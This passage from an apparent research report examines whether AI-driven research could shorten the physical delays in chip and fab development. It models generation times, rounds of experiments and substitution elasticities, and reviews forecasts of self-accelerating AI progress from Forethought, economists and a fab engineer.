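| Always 6 months | 6 months | 96 months | 156 months | One doubling every 6 months |
| Starts at 6 months, falls by a fifth each time | 3½ weeks | 63 months | 66 months | Infinite speed after 66 months |
| The same, but never below 2 months | 2 months | 66 months | 86 months | One doubling every 2 months |

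The last two rows are almost the same for the first ten generations, so someone who had seen only the early generations could not easily tell whether a minimum lay ahead.

For computing speed to blow up, becoming infinite in a finite time, the delays have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite, as they do when each one is a fifth shorter than the last. If each delay is instead six months divided by the number of the generation, the delays are 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and so on. These approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so computing speed would grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

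The series also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research. Forethought cites estimates by the researcher Tom Davidson that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has halved the cost of computing five to seven times, and warns that these estimates may be somewhat too high. At five halvings, each halving takes about 15% more research than the one before. If only the thinking grows by 15% per generation, the series without a delay adds up to 42 months instead of 36, a small difference. If the physical work also grows by 15%, the six-month delay reaches 21 months by the tenth generation, and progress slows. Companies can avoid this if they do the extra physical work in parallel, so the number of experiments that must run in sequence matters more than the total number.

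### Counting the rounds

A more useful formula separates the number of rounds of experiment from the length of each round:

generation time = D/s + kτ

*D* is the time engineers would spend thinking at today's speed, and *s* is how much AI speeds them up. *k* is the number of rounds that have to happen one after another, and *τ* is the length of each round. With 18 months of thinking and six rounds of three months, the total is the same 36 months as before.

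| Change | Calculation | Generation time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 + 6 × 3 | 36 months |
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 1.8 + 6 × 3 | 19.8 months |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 0.18 + 6 × 3 | 18.2 months |
| Thinking 10 times as fast, half as many rounds | 1.8 + 3 × 3 | 10.8 months |
| The same, and each round takes half as long | 1.8 + 3 × 1.5 | 6.3 months |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, removing one round saves three months, while speeding up thinking by another factor of ten saves only 1.6 months.

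Running experiments in parallel is one way to remove rounds. Suppose engineers want the highest temperature at which a manufacturing step still works, and they have 1,000 settings to choose from. If they test one wafer per round, each result can rule out half of the remaining settings, so they need ten rounds. If they test nine evenly spaced settings at once, each round leaves them with a tenth of the range. In general, with *N* possible answers and *m* tests per round,

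k = ln N / ln(m + 1), rounded up

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time at 3 months per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 months |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 months |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 6 months |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 3 months |

The first few extra wafers save a lot of time, but eliminating the last avoidable prototype round takes hundreds more. At least one round is always necessary, however many wafers are used.

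When several settings affect one another, testing every combination at once soon becomes impossible. Lam Research's etching game had 11 controls, and ten values of each would give 100 billion recipes. Engineers have to choose a few to try, and AI that chooses better can reduce *k* as well as *D/s*. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for slow experiments, but maintains that the slowest step still limits the whole process.

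Yudkowsky looked for a clue to the size of *k* in Intel's research budget, which was then about 17% of its sales. Intel could have paid for twice as many researchers, with difficulty, but it hadn't done so to produce new generations twice as fast. He inferred that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others it had yet to make, though he notes that it may instead have been waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere. But a chain of discoveries can consist of ideas, experiments or both, and fast AI would speed up only the ideas.

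He suggests another test that does separate them. If a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, their thinking must be holding it back more than its instruments. Astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute on a large telescope, so thinking faster would do little to speed up their work. Fabs also run day and night, but mainly to make chips for sale, so their hours are a poor guide to what limits research. A better clue would be how long engineers take to decide what to try next once they have results from a test wafer. If they take weeks, faster thinking could save much of that time. If they already plan the next run within hours, it would help only by improving their choices.

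### Overlapping generations

Suppose each chip takes 36 months to develop, and a company assigns successive chips to three teams that start a year apart. A new chip then comes out every 12 months.

| Chip | Work starts | Chip is ready |
|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 36 |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 48 |
| Third | Month 24 | Month 60 |
| Fourth | Month 36 | Month 72 |

If customers discover a weakness in the first chip in month 36, the second and third are already well under way. The fourth, which arrives in month 72, is the first that engineers can design from the start with that weakness in mind. So although the company releases a chip every year, a lesson from one finished chip takes three years to reach another. Engineers can apply some lessons sooner, because test wafers reveal many faults long before a chip is finished and designers can often still make small changes.

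If design took no time, learning the same lesson would take 18 months. The company could start and release a new chip every week, but each design could draw only on finished chips begun at least 18 months earlier. Most of the weekly chips would therefore be variations based on the same knowledge. They could still be valuable if customers want chips for many purposes, but they would not make the company learn many times faster.

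*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and that fixed lags of a few years would only delay that progress. This is true of the lags if they occur once, at the start, while many lines of research advance in parallel. But if each advance depends on the tested result of the previous one, the lag recurs every time. With a three-year lag, only three such advances fit in a decade, however much thinking goes into each.

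### Can thinking replace physical work?

The formulas so far treat thinking and physical work as separate amounts of time. Economists use a more flexible model, in which a company can partly offset a shortage of one with more of the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, computing power and data as inputs whose scarcity could hold back AI research, depending on how well other inputs can replace them.

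The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to laboratory equipment, and companies respond by using 5% more thinking for each unit of equipment, the elasticity is about 0.5. An elasticity of zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If the elasticity is constant and the two inputs have equal weight, the pace of progress is

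pace = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × physical^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs and the pace are 1 at the start. Now keep the physical input at 1 and let thinking grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so thinking^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the result for several elasticities. The 900-fold column uses a scenario from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), in which 30 AI copies replace each employee of an AI company and think 30 times as fast.

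| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 900 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the pace | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No ceiling |

The elasticity matters much less for a tenfold increase in thinking than for a 900-fold one. Forethought put its scenario to five researchers at leading AI companies, who thought computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. Their answer fits the upper rows better than the last row, but they were talking about software experiments.

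The first row, with an elasticity of 0.5, is Amdahl's law in another form. The formula becomes 1 / (½/thinking + ½/physical), so ten times the thinking shortens a generation from 36 months to 19.8. With a higher elasticity, better thinking also replaces some of the physical work. At 0.8, ten times the thinking would cut the generation to 13.4 months. Thinking would take 1.8 of those months, leaving time for about four three-month rounds instead of six.

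The economists' formula sets no minimum length for an experiment, so it can give impossible answers for chips when thinking becomes extremely abundant. With unlimited thinking and an elasticity of 0.8, the generation would take 2¼ months, one-sixteenth as long, but a single round of wafers takes three months in this example.

### What economists have measured

The closest estimate to the one needed here comes from Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between research labor and research capital, such as laboratories and computers, is 0.7 to 0.8 in the United States. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. Their data cover 1968 to 2019, with patent applications as the output. Over those years research capital grew by 3.4% a year and patent applications by 3.2%, while research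 labor grew by only 2.1%. They conclude that researchers have lacked equipment, and that new ideas have not become harder to find as such. If labor and capital are given equal weights, the estimated range limits progress to between five and 16 times the present pace.

However, Growiec and colleagues measure research capital in money, adding up past research investment and writing off 15% of the total each year. Research spending includes a lot of pay, so their figure probably contains past thinking as well as equipment. It also combines equipment that raises throughput with equipment that shortens the lag.

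For AI companies, the answer depends heavily on how the physical input is measured. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) compared staff numbers, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used much more of it per person. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, high enough that thinking could easily replace computing. But the largest AI models grew enormously over the same years, so a realistic experiment also needed more computing. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to about zero.

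Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and on the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Neither is reliable, but the contrast between them is relevant to chips because a fab can make many more test wafers each year without completing any more successive rounds. If progress depends on the number of wafers, engineers can replace some with analysis and buy more of those they still need, but money helps much less if progress depends on completed rounds.

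Other models use elasticities from the wider economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61 for AI research, with a range from zero to 0.83, and notes that earlier growth models used values between 0.5 and 0.67. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.61 limits the gain to a factor of about three, but across his range the limit runs from no gain to a factor of about 30. His model also includes a penalty for parallel research because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts, so a million AI engineers would achieve less than the elasticity alone suggests.

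The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that such borrowed values may be too low for AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because companies eventually reorganize to make better use of whatever has become plentiful. The writer thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

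The first two objections apply equally to chips. The third is weaker for chips, because reorganizing a fab around abundant thinking could mean designing new machines and waiting for them to arrive. The writer also bases the high estimate partly on tricks that suit software, such as running experiments at a much smaller scale. The writer says these tricks have no clear counterpart in a washing machine factory. They have only a limited counterpart in a fab, because a smaller test still needs the same steps.

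A reader of the essay raised a deeper problem with the ceilings. Suppose the whole AI industry had its present computers but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee. Someone who applied the same formula, starting from Bob's pace, might conclude that billions of superintelligences could make progress only about four times as fast as Bob. Today's companies already progress much faster than that. The mistake is to give thinking and physical inputs equal weight when thinking is obviously scarce.

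If thinking has weight *w* instead of ½, the ceiling becomes

(1 − w)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Weight on thinking | Ceiling at elasticity 0.5 | Ceiling at elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 123 |

At an elasticity of 0.8, increasing the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the ceiling about thirtyfold, so a precise elasticity would be of little use without a good estimate of the weight.

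*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labor makes up about 70% of American research spending. With the paper's elasticity of 1, ten times the thinking gives five times the research effort, before any penalty for parallel work, and there is no ceiling. But labor's share of spending can differ greatly from its share of the schedule. Keeping a few test chips in an oven for six weeks costs very little, but it adds six weeks to the schedule if the company can't start production until they come out.

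For these reasons, the durations of particular steps are a better guide to how fast chips can improve than an economy-wide elasticity. An elasticity is still a useful reminder that the number of rounds isn't fixed and that better thinking may reduce it.

### Jalapeño with instant design

Jalapeño's planned schedule had 16 months before tape-out, six for manufacturing and seven from bring-up to first deployment. Counting everything before tape-out as thinking, and everything after it as physical work, gives

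- at the actual speed: 16 + 6 + 7 = 29 months
- with thinking ten times as fast: 1.6 + 6 + 7 = 14.6 months
- with thinking that takes no time: 0 + 6 + 7 = 13 months

With instant design, the project would have taken 13 months, making it 2.2 times as fast as it actually was. At the old design speed, it would have taken 38 to 44 months, or about three times as long as with instant design.

The division at tape-out is approximate. Engineers tune software during bring-up, and if two of the last seven months were thinking time, the limit would be 11 months and the speed-up 2.6. But hiring people and running the final design checks take time that faster thinking can't entirely remove. If four of the first 16 months had to remain, the limit would be 17 months and the speed-up 1.7. A second manufacturing run to fix a fault would add about six months if the team had to wait for it before deploying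 anything.

These figures apply to a new chip on an existing process. A new process typically takes one to two years to reach a good yield. If Jalapeño had first had to wait for that, 25 to 37 months of physical work would have remained even with instant thinking, unless better thinking also reduced the number of rounds.

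## Will AI shorten the physical delays, or advance without new hardware?

AI-driven hardware growth can keep accelerating if the physical delays keep shrinking, but it can only be steady if they never change. Forecasters who agree on how slow chip-making is today can therefore make very different predictions, depending on how they think AI will affect the delays. Some also expect better software to improve AI so much that it hardly needs new chips.

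### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training methods and data, which lead to better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design that people now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the improved chips run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run more chip factories.

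| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | 80% | 5 factors of ten |

The last column counts effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Six factors of ten means a millionfold increase. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for the software and chip technology loops combined, and at 90% for all three. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation, conflict and anything else people might do to slow AI down.

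Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research comes first because AI companies have all the data they need to automate their own. Chip engineers' work is harder to automate because they work for other companies, often learn from a more senior engineer, and need physical experiments to test their ideas. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots.

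The delay given for chip technology fits a new chip made on an existing process. OpenAI, for example, planned to deploy its first Jalapeño chips about 13 months after tape-out. The delay doesn't fit a new kind of machine, since the original EUV machines took nine years from first delivery to a product. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges this difference in an appendix. Fabs can often start making a new design at once, but ASML's new machines have to be built and installed in fabs first.

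### What the percentages measure

The chances in the table are about returns on research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains these returns with a simple system that reinvests a tenth of its output. If 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, the system adds 2 units of input, so its input grows by 1%. Once input has doubled to 400, the system needs 40 units of output to keep growing at 1%. If it produces 60, growth rises to 1.5%.

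Davidson and colleagues use *r* for the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1. The human population met this condition for most of history. It took 660 years to double from 400 million, starting around 1100, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, starting in 1960. Growth has slowed since then, and Davidson and colleagues expect every accelerating loop to slow eventually.

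For chip technology, they start from Davidson's earlier estimate that each doubling of hardware research has doubled computing performance per dollar about five times. That research included laboratories, equipment and test wafers as well as thinking, which they assume makes up 60% of the total, so they lower *r* from about 5 to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips can train more capable AI systems as well as run more copies of them. They reduce it to about 4 because engineers have already found the easiest improvements, and somewhat further to allow for the view of some experts that today's chip technology is nearing its limits. The final *r* is still well above 1.

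The reduction from 5 to 3 is the step that physical delays affect most. Multiplying by 0.6 assumes that extra thinking stays equally useful however much of it there is, which is true only if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical research is 1. At a lower elasticity, each further doubling of thinking adds less. If *r* starts at 4 and thinking starts with 60% of the influence on progress, the loop stops accelerating when that share has fallen to 15%. In the economists' formula from the previous section, with a weight of 0.6 on thinking and a fixed amount of physical research, this happens when thinking has grown by a factor of

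8.5^(σ/(1−σ))

| Elasticity (σ) | Growth in thinking before the loop stops accelerating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 times |
| 0.7 | about 150 times |
| 0.8 | about 5,200 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Growiec and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 for American research as a whole. If that also holds for chips, the loop could keep accelerating for quite a while without more laboratories or test wafers. The 65% therefore doesn't depend on physical research being unimportant.

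But *r* leaves out time. In Yudkowsky's equation for researchers who run on their own chips, each doubling of speed takes the same amount of research, so returns are better than in any of these estimates. Even with those returns, a fixed six-month delay limits growth to one doubling every six months. Chip technology could therefore pass Forethought's test and still improve only as fast as fabs can produce new generations.

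### How far today's kind of chip can improve

The estimate of six factors of ten comes from energy use. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from today's chips, which do about 10^13 calculations per joule of energy. Landauer's limit, a principle in physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and a joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. If each calculation erases ten bits, the best possible chip of the usual kind could do 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. That is three million times as many as today, or about six and a half factors of ten.

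Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that only about a 200-fold improvement is available within the current technology, which is between seven and eight doublings. If each generation doubled efficiency and took 13 months, as Jalapeño would have with instant design, engineers would use up that room in a little over eight years. If each generation took six months, they would need less than four years.

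The remaining factor of 15,000 would require chips that work fundamentally differently. Fabs would probably need new machines and materials to make them, which have had the longest delays. So the table's "many months" and its six factors of ten describe different kinds of improvement. The first two factors of ten could come at the pace of new chip designs, but the other four might come as slowly as EUV did, unless AI first finds a much faster way to develop machines.

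Energy also limits how far chip production can grow. AI chips use an estimated 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Their share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much computing. This figure assumes that solar panels cover much of the planet, so the industry is very far from the energy limit, and it still has trouble getting enough lithography machines.

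### Will the delays shrink?

Forethought gives two reasons why the slowest steps need not limit the pace of hardware progress. AI will automate the steps with the shortest delays first, and the resulting AI progress will help engineers shorten the longer delays. Some of the slowest steps also contribute little to chip progress, which Forethought thinks is driven more by chip design and ASML's research than by basic materials science.

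The first reason is plausible for delays that engineers already know how to cut. In the earlier example of a fab with a 90-day cycle time, wafers spent 60 of the 90 days waiting for machines. AI could persuade the owner to pay for spare capacity, or schedule test wafers better. ASML is already working to shorten its build time, partly by dropping tests. AI could find many more such savings soon after it became good enough to look for them.

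Cutting the time a wafer spends inside the machines is harder. If AI designs an etching machine that works twice as fast, a supplier still has to build and test a prototype, and fabs have to install the production models and prove their processes again. These steps happen at the old speed, so the first big reduction in the delay comes only after a long wait. The examples in the previous section were more optimistic, because in them each generation cut the delay by a fifth from the start.

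The second reason doesn't help much with chips. Leaving out basic materials science removes one slow step, but ASML's research is still included and is also slow.

Forethought itself doesn't treat short delays as certain. It describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible:

- Software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate, so AI progress picks up slowly, at about the pace of 2020–2024, while robots expand production.
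- AI software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down, and hardware takes over at a slow pace.
- AI software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before the burst is over.

Hardware progress starts out fast only in the last of these. That case requires a very large gain from software first and assumes that the AI can quickly turn this gain into working factories and machines.

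Forethought uses fruit flies to show how fast computing power might eventually grow. A fly population can double within days, and because each new fly has a brain, the amount of computing matter doubles too. Forethought adds that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run whatever software someone wants, and that more flexible computing matter might take longer to make. But it would be surprising if evolution had found the fastest possible way to make computing matter.

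Flies also illustrate the difference between lag and throughput. A fly takes about ten days to grow from egg to adult in a warm laboratory. If a population multiplies a hundredfold every two weeks, it doubles about every two days, even though no individual fly develops that fast. The new flies have the same kind of brain as their parents. The example therefore suggests that an existing design can be produced very quickly, as in the chip production loop, but not that the design can be improved very quickly. Breeding a better brain takes many generations, just as developing a better chip-making process takes many rounds of wafers.

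Forethought suggests, as a theoretical limit rather than a forecast, that effective compute might at most double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as it does now. For chips, this limit depends on fabs being able to make a chip in a day. If they could, there would be no obvious reason for chip technology to improve more slowly than software.

### An estimate from inside a fab

An engineer who builds AI systems for one of Samsung's American fabs expects the delays to stay largely in place, at least at first. The engineer estimates that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed from tomorrow, the growth rate of chip production would rise by 20–30% over the next two to three years. Annual growth would increase from 14% to 16.8–18.2% for advanced chips, from the 7-nanometer generation onward, and from 7% to 8.4–9.1% for all chips.

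Production doubles in 5.3 years at 14% annual growth, and in 4.1 to 4.5 years at the higher rates. After three years, fabs' output of advanced chips would be 8–11% higher than without AI.

The engineer's main reasons are that ASML's output is limited and that finding faults and raising yield requires running real wafers, which has taken one to two years for leading processes. Smaller delays add up too. Concrete needs about a month to reach its full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults appear. AI could still help a great deal with planning, analyzing defects and training technicians.

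The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots would barely change the result. Leading fabs already process and move wafers automatically, and people mainly repair and maintain the machines. A robot could cause enormous losses by confusing two similar seals, so a fab would test it for months before trusting it. Fabs are short of technicians, but an entry-level course takes only eight to ten weeks and a full qualification about two years.

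The engineer is 70–80% confident about the bottlenecks but calls the growth figure a guess, and admits that companies keep much of the relevant information secret. The engineer did not calculate the 20–30% range from the length of each delay, so nobody can check why the bottlenecks would lead to that range rather than to 5% or 60%. Two early passages mistakenly give ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter, but this doesn't change the conclusion because the later, more detailed discussion uses the correct figure of 65 a year.

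ASML's recent history suggests that the range may be too low. At 14% growth, fabs with 100 units of capacity at the start of 2025 would have added 14 units that year. If additions had then risen in step with ASML's EUV shipments, from about 44 machines in 2025 to 65 in 2026, fabs would have added 20.7 units in 2026 (14 × 65/44). That is about 18% growth on the 114 units they had by then, close to the top of the engineer's range. A surge in orders would have produced this growth without any AI that can do all office work. The comparison is rough because fabs need many other machines, and a machine shipped this year may not print chips for sale until the next. ASML has also used up some of its easiest gains, so a second surge would be harder.

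The engineer lists five things that would justify a higher estimate. The first is a simulation that predicts yield without test wafers. The second is ASML going from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML currently plans to make about 110 in 2028. The others are concrete that reaches full strength in hours, a new way of printing chips without EUV, and a case from another industry in which automation removed the need for repeated physical trials. Boeing's wings are only a partial precedent, because better simulation reduced wind-tunnel testing but didn't end it.

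The estimate covers how many chips fabs make, not how good each chip is. A design like Jalapeño's successor could double the useful work per wafer while production grew by only 18%. The engineer recognizes this and treats chip design and software as separate routes to faster AI. Forethought's longer forecast could also be right about the 2030s or 2040s even if the engineer is right about the first three years.

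### Robots that build factories

Robots could be more useful outside the fab, where people mine materials, pour concrete, make machine parts and install equipment. Some researchers expect this to lead to an "industrial explosion," in which robot-run factories build more robots and factories, which then build still more.

In the first stage, which would need no robots, AI would direct human workers through phones, cameras and headsets, and plan the work of whole companies. Supporters of the idea estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and companies about three times, and that twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Multiplying these estimates gives roughly ten times the physical output.

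The threefold gain for companies comes from bringing average firms up to the level of the best ones. This could help a builder or a supplier of ordinary parts, but TSMC, ASML and Zeiss are already the best firms in their fields. Chip-making may therefore gain less from this stage than the rest of the economy does.

In the second stage, robots would replace the human workers. One estimate of how fast production could then grow is based on American manufacturers, which add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they turned everything they made into new buildings and equipment, they could double these in about two years. Good management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. But the economy as a whole now reinvests only about a fifth of its output, and at that rate the two-year doubling would take about ten years.

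A second estimate concerns how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively, could earn six times as much, or $240,000. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Counting the factories that make the robots raises the estimate to between one and two years, or about a year if AI also removes the cost of human office work.

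Both calculations use money, so they don't show how long particular things take. A fab takes at least two years to build and get running, even for TSMC in Taiwan. The number of fabs could still double every year, but companies would have to start a huge number of them early. If the world started with 100 leading fabs and doubled them every year, it would go from 400 to 800 in the third year, so companies would have to start building those 400 new fabs in the first year, when no more than 200 existed. Each would also need lithography machines, which are already scarce. Supporters of the industrial explosion accept that one kind of equipment that improves slowly could hold back all the rest.

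Some of today's delays would shrink if enough workers were available. TSMC's first Arizona fab was short of experienced installers, and ASML has had trouble hiring. Robots could fix both problems even if each wafer and mirror still took as long to make.

In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that in the long run, machines able to replicate themselves would raise economic growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Automating research without automating production might not have the same effect. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops beyond software would take five to 20 years rather than a few months. Even five years would leave time to build several fabs one after another.

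### Progress on the chips that already exist

Better chips account for a fairly small part of recent AI progress. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) divide the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on AI hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI software 3-fold. Together, these factors increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which the researchers round down to 10-fold and consider a cautious estimate.

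The next table changes one or two factors at a time.

| Scenario | Calculation | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 | 11 times |
| Chips stop improving | 2.5 × 3 | 7.5 times |
| Chips stop improving and spending stops growing | 3 | 3 times |
| Chips improve twice as fast | 1.5² × 2.5 × 3 | 17 times |
| Software improves twice as fast | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3² | 34 times |

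Doubling the pace of software progress would speed up AI more than a complete halt in chip technology would slow it down. Software also has the shortest delays, because a company can try a new training method on chips it already owns. If AI speeds up software research enough, AI could keep improving quickly while the next chip factory is being built.

The returns on software research are less certain than those on hardware. Davidson and colleagues give an *r* of 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the true value could easily be below 1. The historical estimates they cite vary by field, from 0.8 for computer chess to 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems) and 1.4 for training programs to recognize images. Software has shorter delays than chip technology but lower returns, which is partly why Forethought thinks a burst of software progress could come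 first and then run out.

Software research may also need new chips. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, which takes a great deal of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and 90% to experiments and other training. If AI supplied a thousand times as many researchers without more chips, they would have to share the same machines. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so it is unclear how much this would slow them down.

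A related problem is that many software improvements may pay off only on very large computers. The same paper cites evidence that training methods have become 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. It gives an extreme model of what this could mean, in which *A* is the quality of the software, *T* is the computing power used for training, and *C* is the capability of the resulting AI:

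C = min(A, T) × T

The "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. With 100 units of computing, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds no capability until the company gets more chips. If capability worked this way, an AI company that automated all its software research would soon be waiting again for fabs to make more chips.

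The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation. Computing has grown so fast that researchers have had good reason to look for methods that work best on very large systems. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could instead look for methods that get more out of a fixed supply. They may find plenty, because few people have had much reason to search for them.

### Is software progress already feeding itself?

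*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) also estimates how close the software loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. Its lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. The paper multiplies three effects: how much software improves with more research, how much research increases with more capable AI, and how much AI capability increases with better software. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without any growth in chips or staff.

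Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. They set the first effect at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5. The second effect therefore has to be at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

which means that each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

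To estimate the actual figure, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

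A gain of 15% per point would have required a total gain of about ninefold. The authors think even fourfold is very likely too high, so by this calculation the software loop was not yet accelerating on its own in 2026. But they expect the gain per point to be rising and don't rule out it passing 15% soon. One sign is OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

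The calculation is fragile because it depends on a survey of people's own impressions and takes the tripling of research effort from years when AI did little of the work. It also holds the supply of chips fixed and leaves hardware research for later work. If chips kept improving too, AI progress could accelerate before the software loop was strong enough by itself, which is why Forethought's chances are higher for the combined loops than for software alone.

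### Research that has to happen in order

Another simulation, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), does include research outside software. It combines full automation of software research with automation of just 5% of the work in other sectors. In the model, growth becomes infinite within six years because advances in one research field help the others and the extra economic output pays for more research.

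They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet in a fab, because AI can't take over a 90-day wait for a wafer. Six years would be enough to develop about five chips in sequence at Jalapeño's physical pace of 13 months each, but only a few new processes. Most of the growth in those years would therefore have to come from software or more chips of existing kinds, unless the delays had already become much shorter.

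Genewein and colleagues expect such a loop to be slowed by physical work, such as making better AI chips, which they write "cannot be sped up arbitrarily." AI researchers that exist only as software would also have to wait for larger and larger experiments. But Genewein and colleagues note that more capable AI might need fewer experiments because it would start from better hypotheses, and they leave open how large the slowdown would be.

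Phil Trammell, the economist who wrote the growth review with Korinek, has proposed a way to include such waiting in economic models. Most of these models assume that adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. However many engineers it hires, it won't succeed within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A second team doing the same work at the same time adds almost nothing, since the factory needs each idea only once.

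Trammell suggests that useful research is equal to the smaller of two quantities. One is the amount of research effort available. The other is the amount that people can divide up and use at once with current tools. AI could increase the first enormously while the second hardly changed. He distinguishes three cases:

- If the tools for dividing up research improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right and progress explodes.
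- If the tools improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, progress explodes later.
- If the tools improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

Software research has the same problem in a milder form. Each step in a training run depends on earlier steps, so more chips can run more experiments in parallel but can't shorten any one of them. Researchers also can't try every possible model at once, because a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, too many to store.

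For chips, one such tool would be a simulator accurate enough for a thousand AI engineers to test ideas on the same process without waiting for wafers. Engineers have simulators this accurate for circuit timing, but for plasma etching they still need measurements from real machines. The second quantity in Trammell's model therefore depends partly on physical experiments, and may rise slowly just when AI makes research effort abundant.

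Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. A chipmaker could run a similar test on an etching step. It would give one group of agents ten times as much computing power as another but the same number of test wafers per week, then compare how many weeks each group took to find a working recipe.
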